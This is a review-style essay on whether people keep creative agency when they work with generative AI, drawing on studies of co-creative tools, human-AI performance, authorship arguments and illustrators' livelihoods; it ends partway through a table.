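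Their case for keeping people in charge relies heavily on the claim that language models have architectural limits. They argue that a system trained to predict likely words can't reliably produce surprising combinations and lacks the understanding needed to judge creative work. This is a weak basis for their case, because their own paper describes a training method that made outputs more novel, diverse and surprising to human judges, though it often reduced their quality. The paper also reports that small specialised models often outperform larger ones, and even people, on tasks in their domain. Both results suggest that training can change much of what they attribute to architecture.

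A designer should decide how her poster looks because she has her own reasons for wanting it to look a certain way. Even a program with excellent taste would be replacing her choice with its own. This is a better argument for human authority than the claim that machines decide badly, which gets weaker as machines improve.

### AI as a material to work with

Andersson and Elmqvist (2026), in *Material for Thought*, also want AI to expand what people can do, but they prefer to call it a medium. They worry that co-creative language can obscure who owns the work. They also object to systems that make the person a judge of the machine's advice, because people then put effort into checking outputs when they could be exploring.

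Andersson and Elmqvist build on the philosopher Donald Schön's account of skilled work as a conversation with materials. An architect sketches a layout, sees what the sketch reveals and revises it. A potter presses the clay, feels how it responds and presses again. Andersson and Elmqvist argue that language models, unlike clay, tend strongly towards agreement. Simulated characters settle their quarrels too soon unless the writer keeps intervening.

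Their writing system, Loom, has four activities:

- *Shape.* The writer sets the scene and gives each character goals, flaws, relationships and secrets.
- *Observe.* A separate language-model agent runs each character, and the writer watches them talk without a script.
- *Stir.* If the scene becomes predictable, she types an event such as "The power goes out", which all the characters perceive.
- *Select.* She compares two versions of the scene side by side and chooses which to continue. She can then reshape the characters and start again.

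The characters also forget things. Each keeps the last five messages in working memory and retains an older message only if a language model rates its emotional impact highly enough, so a character might forget small talk but remember an insult.

In Loom, the writer interrupts the system, which reverses the roles in Sentient Sketchbook. She has a clear way to steer and can see what follows from each intervention, but she doesn't write the dialogue. Andersson and Elmqvist compare her to a generative artist, who owns a system without choosing every output. The comparison is imperfect because generative artists design their systems, while Loom's user configures one that somebody else designed.

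The paper argues for a way of working and illustrates it with an example, but it describes no trial with writers. Andersson and Elmqvist expect writers to develop a feel for the system. They regard the finished story as the least important outcome, though a novelist with a contract would probably disagree.

### Support, synergy and symbiosis

In *Extended Creativity*, Gaggioli, Bartolotta and colleagues (2025) describe three modes of working with AI, allowing for both tools and partners. They illustrate each mode with an invented person.

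| Mode | Example | The AI's autonomy, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Maria, a graphic designer, has software adjust brightness and contrast across many images and makes all the aesthetic decisions | 1–2: predictable |
| Synergy | Leo, a novelist, asks a language model for unexpected continuations, then selects and reshapes them | 3–4: adapts to the user |
| Symbiosis | Sofia, a composer, imagines a motif, and a brain-computer interface turns it into music and feeds new possibilities back to her | 4–5: can alter its own behaviour |

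The modes can coexist in one project. Leo might use the model as a partner for developing his plot and as a tool for checking his spelling. Gaggioli and colleagues also allow for rivalry, in which the AI provokes the person into doing something different.

They also rate each mode for the AI's "agency", meaning how far people perceive it as an influential participant. This perception can differ from the AI's actual influence. A chatty program could seem like a partner while changing very little, and an unannounced default setting could determine half the poster without anyone seeing it as a participant.

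Symbiosis is still largely theoretical. Gaggioli and colleagues' current example is a dress that turns its wearer's brain activity into movement and light, which is far from composing music with her. They suggest that symbiosis might one day produce work that transforms a whole field. But Sofia experiences the AI as part of her own thinking, so she may not be able to tell which ideas came from it, and she can't refuse a proposal she doesn't recognise as one. The argument that a partner enlarges a person's agency is therefore weakest for symbiosis, the closest of the three partnerships.

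### Do people and AI do better work together?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested the common assumption that a good partnership produces better work than either partner could alone. Their meta-analysis covered 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together.

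They ask whether a person and a system together outperform the person alone, and whether they outperform the better of the two. They call the first "human augmentation", regardless of who makes the decisions, and the second "synergy". Three tasks from their collection show how the answers can differ.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Gain over people | Gain over the better of the two |
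|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |
| Summarising a post, scored out of 7 | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

Vaccaro and colleagues converted these different measures to Hedges' g so that they could pool them. Hedges' g is the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. On average, human–AI combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the human or the AI did better alone (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

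Combining people and AI produced a gain of 0.46 over the better of the two when the people were better, and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. In more than 95 per cent of the systems the person made the final decision, as Gallotta and colleagues recommend. Letting people make the final decision may therefore sometimes make the result worse, at least by the measures these experiments used.

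For tasks that involved creating content, the average effect of collaboration was +0.19 relative to the better partner working alone. Only 34 of the 370 results came from such tasks, and the confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48, so the true average could be a small loss or a medium gain. The difference from decision tasks, which averaged −0.27, was statistically significant. Later accounts have overstated the result for creation tasks. Andersson and Elmqvist write that these tasks "showed performance gains", and the press release, MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), says the partnerships "showed much promise in creative tasks". The data suggest that collaboration works better for creating than for deciding, but they don't establish that it beats the better partner working alone.

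"Creation" was also a broad category that covered any open-ended response. It included a summarising task in which the AI drafted a summary for a person to edit, and results from that task tell us little about inventing a story. Most of the AI systems in the collection were not generative, and the search ended only seven months after the release of ChatGPT.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) limited their follow-up, *AutoAnalysis*, to generative AI. AI agents found the studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers, with small checks by the researchers. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53. Only 171 results also allowed a comparison with the better of people alone and AI alone, and in these the combinations fell short by 0.35. The paper doesn't report this comparison separately for creation tasks, so the promising result from 2024 remains unconfirmed. Combinations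 did better where people and AI handled different parts of the task, but this finding was exploratory, and other differences between the experiments might explain it.

These results are evidence against the idea that a human-AI pair will normally outperform its stronger member. They are less directly relevant to agency, since a designer might reasonably prefer a slightly worse poster that she shaped to a better one she was given. Tests of AI models don't fill this gap, because recent creativity benchmarks measure models working alone, as Singla, Ravichander and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-AI Co-Creativity*. A model that writes better stories by itself won't necessarily help a novelist more.

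### Responsibility and trust

Critics of the word "partner" think it hides who is responsible. Shneiderman made the same objection to news stories that blamed the computer. Researchers who favour partnership also see this problem. Gaggioli and colleagues say that authorship becomes more confused as AI moves from tool to partner. Gallotta and colleagues warn that the boundary between human intent and machine output can become so unclear that assigning credit or accountability is nearly impossible.

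Their answer is to give the user final authority and keep a record of contributions, though they admit that such a record can't measure creative shares well. In their example, one writer might supply 20 per cent of the text and 80 per cent of the vision, while another accepts most of a model's text uncritically. They doubt that an objective measure would mean anything in many cases. Responsibility is easier to record, however. If a club's poster has the wrong date, the club needs to know who approved it, whatever percentage of it the designer created.

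Calling a system a partner may also invite too much trust, since people tend to give a partner the benefit of the doubt. Trust in AI advice is a concern more generally. Andersson and Elmqvist cite an experiment by Bansal and colleagues in which explanations made people more likely to agree with an AI's recommendations, whether right or wrong. That experiment concerned decision-making aids and didn't test the effect of calling a system a partner, so how much the label adds is unknown.

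Defenders of the partner view can reply that a good partner disagrees, and that software that raises objections should encourage less deference than software that only delivers a polished answer. Singla and colleagues report a related proposal by Hwajung Hong, a speaker at their 2026 workshop, to cast the AI as a naive mentee. To explain to a beginner why the trio should look dangerous, a designer has to work out her reasons, and she is unlikely to defer to the beginner's taste.

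Getting people to use such systems may be difficult. Andersson and Elmqvist cite work by Buçinca and colleagues on interfaces that make people think before they accept an AI's advice. These interfaces reduced overreliance but didn't eliminate it, and users least liked the versions that worked best. Andersson and Elmqvist hope that writers will mind the effort less in Loom, where creating conflict between the characters is part of writing the story.

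## Whether directing a generator counts as creating

A designer who gets a poster by typing one line into an image generator doesn't draw or set type. People who think she has still created the poster compare her to a film director, who may never touch the camera. Sceptics say she is more like a customer who orders a picture from an illustrator and picks a favourite sketch. Directors and customers both give instructions while somebody else does the work, so the disagreement is about how much the instructions must contain and how closely the result has to follow them.

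### The case for delegation

Cao argues that neither the amount of manual work nor the degree of automation determines who the author of a work made with AI is. Someone can hand over most of the execution and still decide the theme, the structure and the standards for judging the result, just as an architect can design a concert hall that others build.

Delegation can also free attention, as Licklider hoped. If a designer doesn't have to cut a saxophonist out of a photograph by hand, she has more time to decide whether the poster needs one. But she might use that time to make more posters instead, especially if her employer expects them. Working on the details can also be part of the thinking, as it was for the choreographers Shneiderman described.

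The argument from access seems stronger. Cao points out that a person who can't paint may still have very fine observations about other people's lives, and that such a person lacks technique, not judgement. In *How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (Liu, Kwan and colleagues, 2026), one interviewee described designing posters for his coffee shop with generative AI. He called his method "all try and fail", but preferred it to hiring someone. With a designer, he might well have decided less about the posters himself.

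The strength of this argument depends on the medium. In the Center for Digital Humanities' *The Incompatibilities Between Generative AI and Art* (2025), an interview at Princeton, the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang observed that writing has very little overhead, whereas a film's budget determines what its makers can attempt. A teenager can write a space battle but can't afford to film one. A video generator therefore removes a financial barrier that mostly doesn't exist for writing, although writers can face other barriers, such as working in a second language.

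### Adobe's Creative Agent

Adobe, which makes Photoshop, now sells this kind of delegation. On 10 November 2026 it expanded its Creative Agent, which takes instructions in ordinary language and carries them out using Adobe's software and a range of AI models. Adobe (2026) said in its announcement that creators "remain in the director's chair". The agent powers an assistant in Firefly, Adobe's AI creative studio, and that assistant is still in beta, according to Constantin (2026), in *Adobe Firefly agent now plans the work and picks the AI model*.

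| Step | What the agent does | Where the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences | Applies saved formats, colours, brand guidelines, characters and products to every project | She sets them once, beforehand |
| Request | Takes an instruction in ordinary words | She writes it |
| Plan | Shows what it intends to do | She can edit and approve the plan, or let the agent run without a review |
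| Model | Picks an AI model to suit the output | She can pick the model herself |
| Production | Carries out the steps | She can guide it step by step, or delegate tasks that continue in the background |
| Finishing | Works inside Firefly's image, video and design editors | She can change one part of an image and keep the rest exactly as it was |

A designer who uses all of these openings has a lot of control. She could ask for a poster for the jazz trio, delete "create nightclub background" from the plan, choose the model whose lighting she likes and correct the pianist's hands. But everything after the request is optional. If she leaves the choice of model on automatic and lets the agent run, she only writes a sentence and receives a poster, much as she would with an ordinary generator.

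Approving a plan also leaves some choices open. A plan can list a mood board, a background and a headline without mentioning how old the musicians look or whether anyone is smiling. Those choices appear only in the finished image, where she has to notice them before she can change them. The saved preferences raise a smaller problem, since colours she chose for good reasons in January will reappear in November unless she thinks to question them.

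Adobe is also previewing agents that sort files, check quality and prepare content for different channels while the user is away. Constantin reports that they will reach beta in early 2027, and that users will set the goal and review the plan before the agents start. Most of that work is routine, and a designer loses little by handing it over. Preparing content for different channels is a less clear case, because cropping a poster for a phone screen may mean deciding which musician to leave out.

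In a companion announcement about its professional software, Adobe (2026) promised that the agent would give creatives "more time for their craft". Like the line about the director's chair, this is a vendor's claim about a new product. In the Firefly announcement, Adobe quotes a survey in which 78 per cent of creators say creative AI has accelerated the growth of their business or following. This doesn't show that they control more of the work or spend the time they save on their craft.

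### The argument from choices

Chiang (2024) makes the best-known case against counting directing a generator as creating, in *Why A.I. Isn’t Going to Make Art*. He describes art as the result of many choices. A writer chooses almost every word, consciously or not, so a 10,000-word story takes something like 10,000 choices, while a 100-word prompt contains about 100. The program has to fill in the rest, either by averaging other writers' choices, which gives a bland story, or by imitating one writer, which gives a derivative one.

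Chiang thought ChatGPT's fiction was terrible when he wrote this, but his argument doesn't depend on that. Even if a better model makes better choices, they still aren't the user's. He says that someone who types a one-line request for a knight fighting a dragon can't take credit for an exquisite rendering.

Chiang thinks it misunderstands how art works to say, as defenders of delegation would, that the user makes the important choices and leaves the minor ones to the machine. He doubts that anyone could replace every sentence of a good thriller with another of the same meaning and keep the book as entertaining. Many novelists, he says, have met someone who offers to share a great idea for a novel in exchange for half the proceeds. Such people see writing the sentences as a nuisance, but for a novelist it is a large part of telling the story.

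Max Kreminski (2024), in *The Dearth of the Author in AI-Supported Writing*, makes a related argument from inside the field of creativity support tools. A 1,500-word piece reflects about 1,500 decisions, perhaps slightly fewer where grammar forces a word, and usually many more because the writer also decides on characters, evidence and tone. Until recently, nobody could make a piece longer without deciding what to add, but AI tools now make this possible. Kreminski argues that when a tool expands a one-sentence instruction, the author is still present, but their intent is spread so thinly over the text that readers may barely feel it.

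This helps explain why critics call AI work soulless and why people who discard dozens of outputs before accepting one can't understand the criticism. Kreminski suggests that most onlookers have mainly seen the output that takes the least effort and can't tell from a finished image how many decisions went into it.

Kreminski also expects inexperienced writers to delegate more, because they are more likely to treat the machine as an authority and less able to recognize a cliché. This complicates the access argument, since the people who gain most from being able to make something may also decide least about what they make. Kreminski proposes building tools that ask questions, offer critiques or supply plot outlines, so that the writer still has to write the prose. Such tools might even lead writers to consider each word more carefully than they could alone.

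In *Ted Chiang Is Wrong About AI Art*, Wong (2024) replies that the number of choices is the wrong test, and asks what ratio of decisions to canvas size would qualify a picture as art. He mentions a Dada collage made by dropping strips of paper and pasting them where they fell, and Salvador Dalí, who fired ink-filled bullets at lithographic stones. The French art establishment once ridiculed Monet and Manet for pictures that took less effort than academic realism.

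Wong is a little unfair to Chiang, who explicitly says that art needn't involve tedium and who cares more about choices than toil. But the examples do show that a work can be art even if its maker didn't determine most of its details. They don't quite show that a prompt is enough. The decision to arrange a collage by letting paper fall was strange and deliberate, and it is what people remember about the work. An image generator also differs from falling paper because it fills in details with patterns from other people's images, so a designer who leaves the details to it gets something closer to a conventional jazz poster than to an accident.

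### Counting the choices in bits

Information theory can put rough numbers on Chiang's argument. One bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options, so choosing one of four equally likely candidates takes two bits. English text carries very roughly one bit per character, because readers can guess much of what comes next. The following figures are only illustrative and are based on six characters per word, including the space.

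| What the person does | Calculation | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a 100-word prompt | 100 × 6 × 1 | 600 |
| Chooses one of four candidates, sixty times | 60 × 2 | 120 |
| Writes a 10,000-word story | 10,000 × 6 × 1 | 60,000 |

Someone who writes the prompt and makes all sixty selections supplies 720 bits, or 1.2 per cent of what the novelist supplied. To make up the difference by selection alone, she would have to choose from four candidates 29,700 times, which would take more than 80 hours at ten seconds a choice. By this measure, Chiang is right that a prompt leaves nearly everything undecided, and choosing from a few results changes that little.

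Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, turned a similar idea into a working measure for text. They use a language model to calculate how improbable a text is, in bits, first without the person's input and then with it. The human share is the drop divided by the original figure. If a text measures 1,000 bits without the prompt and 840 with it, the person contributed 160 bits, or 16 per cent.

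In real conversations with ChatGPT, Xie and colleagues measured a human contribution of about 16 per cent for one creative-writing request and 93 per cent for one request to edit existing text. They also asked annotators which example in each of 1,500 pairs showed more human contribution. The annotators agreed with the measure about 96 per cent of the time, though the researchers had left out pairs whose scores were too close.

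They rightly warn against treating this share as creativity or authorship. Any text a person puts in counts as her contribution, so pasting in somebody else's poem for polishing would earn a very high score. The score also leaves out what she does afterwards, such as choosing among drafts or rearranging them. A prompt can also account for a larger share of a duller story, because bland text is easier to predict and so carries fewer bits.

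Counting bits also doesn't measure importance. "Make the narrator the murderer" is 30 characters long, so at about one bit per character it counts for about 30 bits, but it changes the whole of a detective story. A writer could use far more bits swapping "began" for "started" without anyone noticing. Random letters count for 4.7 bits each, so random typing scores higher per character than a novel.

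The film director Bennett Miller's work with DALL-E 2 is a good test of whether directing a generator counts as creating. According to Chiang, Miller wrote detailed prompts, repeatedly revised the results, and generated more than 100,000 images to arrive at the 20 he exhibited at the Gagosian gallery. Specifying which 20 of 100,000 images to keep takes about 270 bits of information, less than a 50-word prompt contains. Yet the selection depended on months of looking and on professional judgment, and most people would think it mattered more than another 50 words of prompt.

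Chiang concedes Miller's case and says that a person could deserve to be called an artist if a generator let them enter tens of thousands of words over many sessions and control the image in fine detail. He doubted that companies would build such a generator, because their selling point is that people get out much more than they put in. That prediction looks half right given Adobe's 2026 products. Adobe sells editing of single objects in an image, which is close to the fine control Chiang had in mind, in the same package as an agent that needs only a one-sentence instruction.

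Counting a person's choices works well as a warning about long works made from short prompts, but it can't distinguish creating a work from ordering one. That requires knowing which choices the person made and whether the rest of the work depended on them.

### What a photographer chooses

Photography is the obvious precedent, since a camera also produces a detailed picture with little manual work. Chiang suspects that photography didn't look like an art at first because people saw few choices in setting up a camera and starting the exposure. Over time they learned how much a photographer decides, and could see this in the difference between amateur and professional pictures. He doesn't think text-to-image generators offer the same opportunity to make choices. Wong thinks they can, and compares the resistance to them with earlier hostility towards radio, television and the novel.

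Directing an image generator is much like photography in that both involve selecting from many results. A photographer at a jazz club might take 400 pictures and keep two, and those two are her work. Both also produce images with details the person didn't plan. The photographer didn't design the pianist's jacket or the crack in the wall.

The comparison with photography is weaker for the source of the details. The camera records a scene she chose to stand in front of, so she could see the crack before she pressed the button and could move two steps to the left to keep it out of the frame. The image generator produces the crack after she has given the instruction, so she can react to it but couldn't have chosen it by looking. If she asks for the picture again, the crack may be gone and the pianist may have a different face.

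A photograph of the trio also records facts about them, such as the jacket the pianist wore. If the generator invents a jacket, it may suit the mood perfectly, but the audience can learn from it only what sort of jackets jazz pianists wear in pictures.

A photographer doesn't always create more than a person with a generator. Miller chose far more than a tourist who points a phone at a monument without looking. A generator is most like a camera when the user supplies the scene, for example by uploading her own sketch or photograph and asking for changes, because she has already seen and chosen the details she is working with.

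### Directors and architects

How well the comparison with an architect holds depends on how much the instructions specify. An architect's drawings specify where each wall goes, how wide the doors are and what the stairs are made of, so two competent builders working from them will put up nearly the same building. The architect can delegate the building work and keep the authorship because the builders have so little left to decide about the design. A one-line prompt leaves most of the picture to the generator, and two runs of the same prompt can give a smoky basement and a rooftop at sunset.

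Film directors are a closer match, because they leave a lot to other people. A director may tell an actor only that the character is hiding something, and let the actor work out the pauses and glances. But a director typically makes decisions every day for months, watches the takes and asks for another when a glance is wrong. Someone who spends weeks revising one image might fairly claim to work like that, but typing one line is more like commissioning a film and seeing only the finished version.

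The director also works with a cinematographer, an editor, a composer and actors, who all make creative decisions, appear in the credits and have their own claim to the film. They can argue with the director, who then has to defend a decision or change it. A generator can be built to ask questions, but it has no stake in the film and won't refuse to generate a scene because the scene is a cliché.

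This makes the analogy less helpful to the user of a generator than it first appears. A director shares authorship with a crew. If software replaces the crew, their share doesn't automatically pass to the director, who still hasn't chosen the pause or the glance. Cao reaches a compatible conclusion by a different argument, holding that creative work can have several authors and that a person who claims a particular share of the credit should be able to explain how her judgement shaped the decisions involved.

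Ordinary people seem to think roughly this way. Cao cites a 2025 study by Formosa and colleagues in which people attributed less authorship to creators who had received more help, and the decline did not depend entirely on whether the helper was a person or an AI. Cao also cites a 2020 study by Epstein and colleagues, in which describing an AI as an agent with its own standards shifted some credit from the artist to the technology's developers, even when the artist made the final selection. Adobe calls its agent a "creative partner" in the same announcement that describes the customer as the director. If Epstein and colleagues are right, calling the agent a partner may lead people to give the customer less credit for the work.

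### Whose reasons shape the work

Cao proposes asking whether the creator's reasons shaped the work. The proposal starts from meaningful human control, an idea researchers developed for automated systems where a mistake could harm someone. It requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and that an identifiable person understand the system and be able to answer for it. Cao thinks the first requirement needs changing for creative work because creators often don't have all their reasons at the start.

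The revised version has four conditions:

- The creator's reasons can form and change during the work, for instance in response to a surprising output.
- She takes up the new reasons by evaluating them, and doesn't just drift towards whatever the system produces.
- The new reasons make a real difference to what happens next.
- She can reject the system's default direction and start one that it didn't offer.

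Suppose the designer asks for a dangerous-looking trio of musicians at a converted swimming pool, and one of the images includes an empty lifeguard's chair. She realises that the chair is more menacing than the musicians' scowls, so she removes the scowls, puts the chair in the middle and rejects the next six versions because the chair looks too cheerful. On Cao's account this counts as creating, even though the idea came from an accident, because she understood why it worked and changed the later drafts accordingly.

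Now suppose she likes the same image, sends it to the printer and tells the club that the empty chair expresses the danger of jazz. Her explanation might be just as good, but it played no part in making the poster, and she would have sent the image off without it. Cao includes the condition about making a difference partly to rule out explanations that people invent afterwards.

Chiang reaches a similar conclusion when he turns from counting choices to communication. He discusses an Olympics advertisement, later withdrawn, in which a father uses Google's AI to write his daughter's fan letter to an athlete. Nobody expected the girl's letter to be original, he notes, and if she had written it herself it would probably have resembled countless others. It would still have mattered because she meant it. Saying "I'm sorry" likewise involves hardly any choices, but it matters when the speaker means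 it. In both cases, Chiang's argument no longer depends on the number of choices but on whether the words express something the person wanted to say.

One objection to Cao is that artists often work by feel and can't state their reasons. Cao accepts this, but holds that a creator who can say only that "something is wrong here" still has a reason if that judgement consistently guides what she rejects and revises. Another objection is that teachers, markets and other artists shape everybody's reasons. Cao accepts this too, and requires only that the creator be able to notice, question and reject such influences.

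Cao illustrates how this can go wrong with a user who asks for a cat in boots. The system follows the instruction perfectly and produces one. She can regenerate the image as often as she likes, but if the program keeps returning to its house style, she will only get different cats in the same style.

This is the best of the accounts because it explains why the architect is an author and the customer usually isn't, without requiring an author to do the physical work. It also gives sensible answers in mixed cases. The designer who typed "dangerous" and accepted the first result had a reason that affected the picture, so she can claim credit for that effect but not for the composition or the light. The legal answer may be different.

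The weakness of Cao's account is that reasons are hard to observe. Cao suggests questions for creators to ask themselves, such as which impressive output they would refuse and why, and whether someone else using a similar prompt would have got almost the same work. The questions are good, but Cao admits that an articulate person who exercised very little control could answer them well, while someone who controlled everything might struggle to explain it. Cao also admits that nobody has yet turned the account into a measurement.

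### How much control prompting gives

A creator's reasons can shape an image only if the generator responds to them, and researchers can test that more easily. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) distinguish what a model can make from what a user can get it to make. For example, if the perfect poster would be worth 10 to a designer, the best one the model could produce is worth 9, and the one she gets is worth 5, she loses one point to the model's limits and four to the difficulty of steering it. Tests of image quality mostly measure the loss from the model's limits.

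They isolated the second by asking people to reproduce an image with the same model that had produced it, so the target was always within the model's range. They tested ten models on 554 target images, with 277 participants and five attempts at each image. Separate judges found 60 per cent of the attempts unsatisfactory and said they would be very satisfied with only 10 per cent.

Practice during the task helped little. The fifth attempt was closer to the target than the first only 62 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Vafa and colleagues then had a language model rewrite people's first prompts without seeing the target or any results. When they compared the best image from each set of attempts, these blind rewrites achieved 52 per cent of the improvement that people did. So a good part of what felt like steering may have been luck, because more attempts gave more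 chances of a close match.

In more than half of the comparisons, judges thought a person's first prompt described the target better than it described the image the model made from it, so a bad prompt wasn't always the reason an image missed the target.

Vafa and colleagues also tried letting people choose images instead of rewriting prompts. After an initial prompt, the system repeatedly showed two variations, and the user picked one or kept the current image. With a version trained to offer useful variations, people ended closer to the target than they started 74 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent when they rewrote prompts. Each choice among the three images provided about 1.6 bits of information, so all the rounds together provided fewer than ten bits, many times less than a rewritten prompt. The choices were still more effective because the system had selected useful options,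 which is another reason not to judge control by the quantity of input.

The study is a limited guide to creative work. Most people don't design a poster by reproducing a given picture, and a designer who doesn't yet know what she wants may welcome a result she didn't ask for. The models date from early 2025 or before, and the experiment with image choices used a much older one. People could only type prompts, whereas Adobe's editors now let them change one object directly. Current tools probably give more control than the study measured, but it is still hard to say in words what a picture should look like.

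The study by Liu and colleagues shows what directing a generator is like for the people doing it. Between the summers of 2024 and 2025, they interviewed 8 artists and hobbyists, surveyed 159, and then watched 17 carry out four short image-making tasks. For half of the tasks, participants had a simple illustrated guide to how generators work. They didn't measure control directly, and mostly report how people understood the tool, which affects what those people can do with it.

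Ten of the 17 participants said beforehand that they understood how AI image tools work. Many of the group then explained that the program searches the web and combines pictures it finds, or retrieves them from a stored collection. One participant asked the tool to zoom in, and it did not. Before reading the guide, she had assumed that more detail in the prompt would mean more detail in the picture. The guide led her to suspect that the program gives some words priority over others.

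Participants rated their satisfaction at 3.91 out of 5 on average with the guide, compared with 3.36 when they experimented alone. The groups were small and the ratings were self-reported, and Liu and colleagues use them only as background. Four participants resisted the guide because they thought instruction might limit their creativity. One of them said she preferred to follow her own intuition, but she had misunderstood how the program worked.

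When an image came out wrong, several participants blamed their own wording. One said the problem was the prompt and that the AI had "tried its best". Another rated himself "not confused" after a task that centred on a cat, although his first few images had no cat in them, but later admitted it had been a little confusing. People who assume the fault is always in their prompt are likely to keep rewording it, when they might do better to redraw the picture by hand, switch models or ask whether the generator can do what they want.

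## Who decides how creative tools are used at work

Critics who focus on power think that studies of one person using one program leave out the people who most affect whether a tool augments or automates work. Toolmakers decide what the program allows, and employers, clients and platforms decide how workers use it and who keeps the gains. For example, a designer who is very good at steering an image generator may still have only twenty minutes to do it because her employer has promised the client six posters by lunch.

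### The power of toolmakers

*Beyond the Artifact* (Li, Rawn and colleagues, 2023) argues that toolmakers have power over the people who use their tools. Every creative program makes some ways of working easy and others awkward or impossible. These constraints, which the paper calls the tool's "normative ground", are usually unstated, but they shape how people think and express themselves. Toolmakers have this power even when the program is pleasant and efficient, so researchers who only ask about usability will miss it.

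*FabDreamer* (2026), a paper on turning images into layered physical objects, summarises the two remedies that Li and colleagues propose. The first is vertical movement, which lets users inspect and change the work at different levels of abstraction. A designer could open a finished poster and alter the pianist, the room and the lettering on separate layers. The second is horizontal movement, which lets users combine tools through shared formats, so the designer could take those layers into another company's program. Li and colleagues, who studied digital fabrication, warned against all-in-one systems that prevent both kinds of movement.

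*Exploring Normativity in Stable Diffusion* (Mahdavi Goloujeh et al., 2026) applies the idea to an image generator. Participants noticed that the generator simplified what it depicted and favoured default versions. Users tend to accept defaults, and artists "make do" with them. The researchers discuss a feeling of disempowerment among artists but acknowledge that few people have studied it.

Hsueh, Ciolfi Felice and colleagues, in *What Counts as ‘Creative’ Work?*, argue that the phrase "creativity support" covers different definitions of creative work. That seems right, and it makes the toolmaker's position even stronger, because a company that thinks creative work means finished images will build a quite different tool from one that thinks it means sketching.

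Layers and open formats would help a freelancer who chooses her own software much more than an employee whose manager pays only for the first acceptable version, because the employee has no time to use the layers.

### The Turing Trap

In *The Turing Trap*, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) begins by distinguishing machines that let people do new things from machines that copy what people already do. The first kind complements workers, and because the employer needs both, workers can insist on a share of what they produce. The second kind substitutes for workers, who lose bargaining power as a result.

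He next applies the theory of incomplete contracts to knowledge. Under that theory, someone who controls an asset that a business can't do without earns more and has a say in the business's decisions. A skilled person's knowledge is such an asset, and nobody else can own it while it stays in her head. Once software contains that knowledge, a company can own it, copy it and concentrate it in one place. Symrise is a partial example, because its perfumers' corrections helped build the model that now proposes formulas.

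A government could tax the gains from automation and share them out. But Brynjolfsson points out that people whose work nobody needs would have little power to stop a later government from reversing the policy, especially since economic power tends to bring political power. The trap he describes is an equilibrium in which people without power cannot improve their situation.

He thinks too many people have reasons to walk into it:

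- Researchers like to copy human abilities because people have already shown that the task is possible.
- Managers find it easy to swap a machine into an existing task and test whether it saves money, and labour is the biggest cost at almost every company.
- US lawmakers tax work more heavily than capital. In 2021 the top federal rate was 37 per cent on labour income and 20 per cent on long-term capital gains.

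Brynjolfsson also thinks building machines to copy people is a waste. If Daedalus had automated every job in ancient Greece, the Greeks would have had plenty of clay pots and leisure time, but nothing close to modern health or living standards. Most economic value since then has come from new goods and services.

This explains well why a company might choose automation even when augmentation would produce more. However, his "augmentation" is about what people can produce and doesn't require them to make the decisions. An illustrator could become far more productive while a manager chooses the prompts, the style and the final image.

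I also expect complementarity to protect her pay only if she is hard to replace with another person. If the software lets many newcomers do similar work, her employer still needs someone to run it but can hire one of them instead.

### Seventeen painters over five years

For *Where Does the Human End?*, Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed 17 Chinese digital painters from 2021 to 2025, starting before image generators were widely available. The painters were between 19 and 34 years old at the start. Eleven were professionals at game studios, publishing houses or design firms, and six were hobbyists.

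Two researchers interviewed each painter online once a year, for 60 to 90 minutes, using the same guide. They treated each interview as a record of the painter's views that year, so later views didn't replace earlier ones. Some people dropped out or missed a year, which left 17 interviews in 2021, 15 in each of the next two years and 14 in each of the last two. Thirteen painters took part every year.

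In 2021 the painters mostly knew AI from avatar apps, style filters and Photoshop's retouching features. One said it felt like a toy. By 2022 AI images had spread across social media, and many of the painters had turned against them. They called the images soulless or worthless collages, and several worried about training data and copyright. One woman objected that when she draws a forest, she draws the light and air of a place she has been, whereas AI works out what a forest "statistically looks like".

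Between 2022 and 2024, several painters began using AI for limited tasks, such as references, colour schemes, backgrounds and rough sketches to show clients. They still chose and corrected the results. Some had come to admire the images, but deadlines and colleagues influenced the professionals more. One man said in 2022 that he felt out of touch if he ignored the AI drafts in his work group chat. Two years later he still believed his own drawings looked better, but said this didn't matter because AI could finish in a minute what took him ten days.

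Six of the 14 painters who gave interviews in 2025 found AI images monotonous, and four said their communities were splitting into camps for and against AI. Five reported shrinking salaries, fewer opportunities or unemployment.

In 2022, a game artist at a large company was confident that AI couldn't manage the composition and narrative consistency his studio needed. By 2025 he had left. He said he used to make around 7,000 yuan, and that people he knew in the industry were now being offered half that and had to use AI to make up the difference.

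With AI, an illustrator went from one concept drawing a week, which her company considered fast, to three or four a day. Her pay stayed "pretty much the same", and clients asked for more options and more rounds of revision because she was quick. By the usual measure of output, AI had greatly augmented her, but the clients got most of the benefit.

Another participant, a design student who painted as a hobby, went through composition, colour, line and character design, and was no longer sure what he contributed to any of them. "I just don't know where I fit," he said. Better pay wouldn't solve his problem, because it wasn't about a lost salary.

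### Dividing the work, and keeping it divided

Meng and colleagues call what the painters were doing agency partitioning, which means allocating tasks, responsibilities, values and claims between a person and AI at a particular point in creative work. They call later changes to that allocation repartitioning. They also identify six overlapping boundaries, which the painters' accounts help illustrate.

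| Boundary | Example |
|---|---|
| Workflow | A hobbyist sketches by hand, lets AI lay down the base colours, fixes what looks wrong and does the final pass herself |
| Authorship | She says these four steps are the only way the drawing still feels like hers |
| Aesthetic signature | A professional uses AI for backgrounds but never for a character's face |
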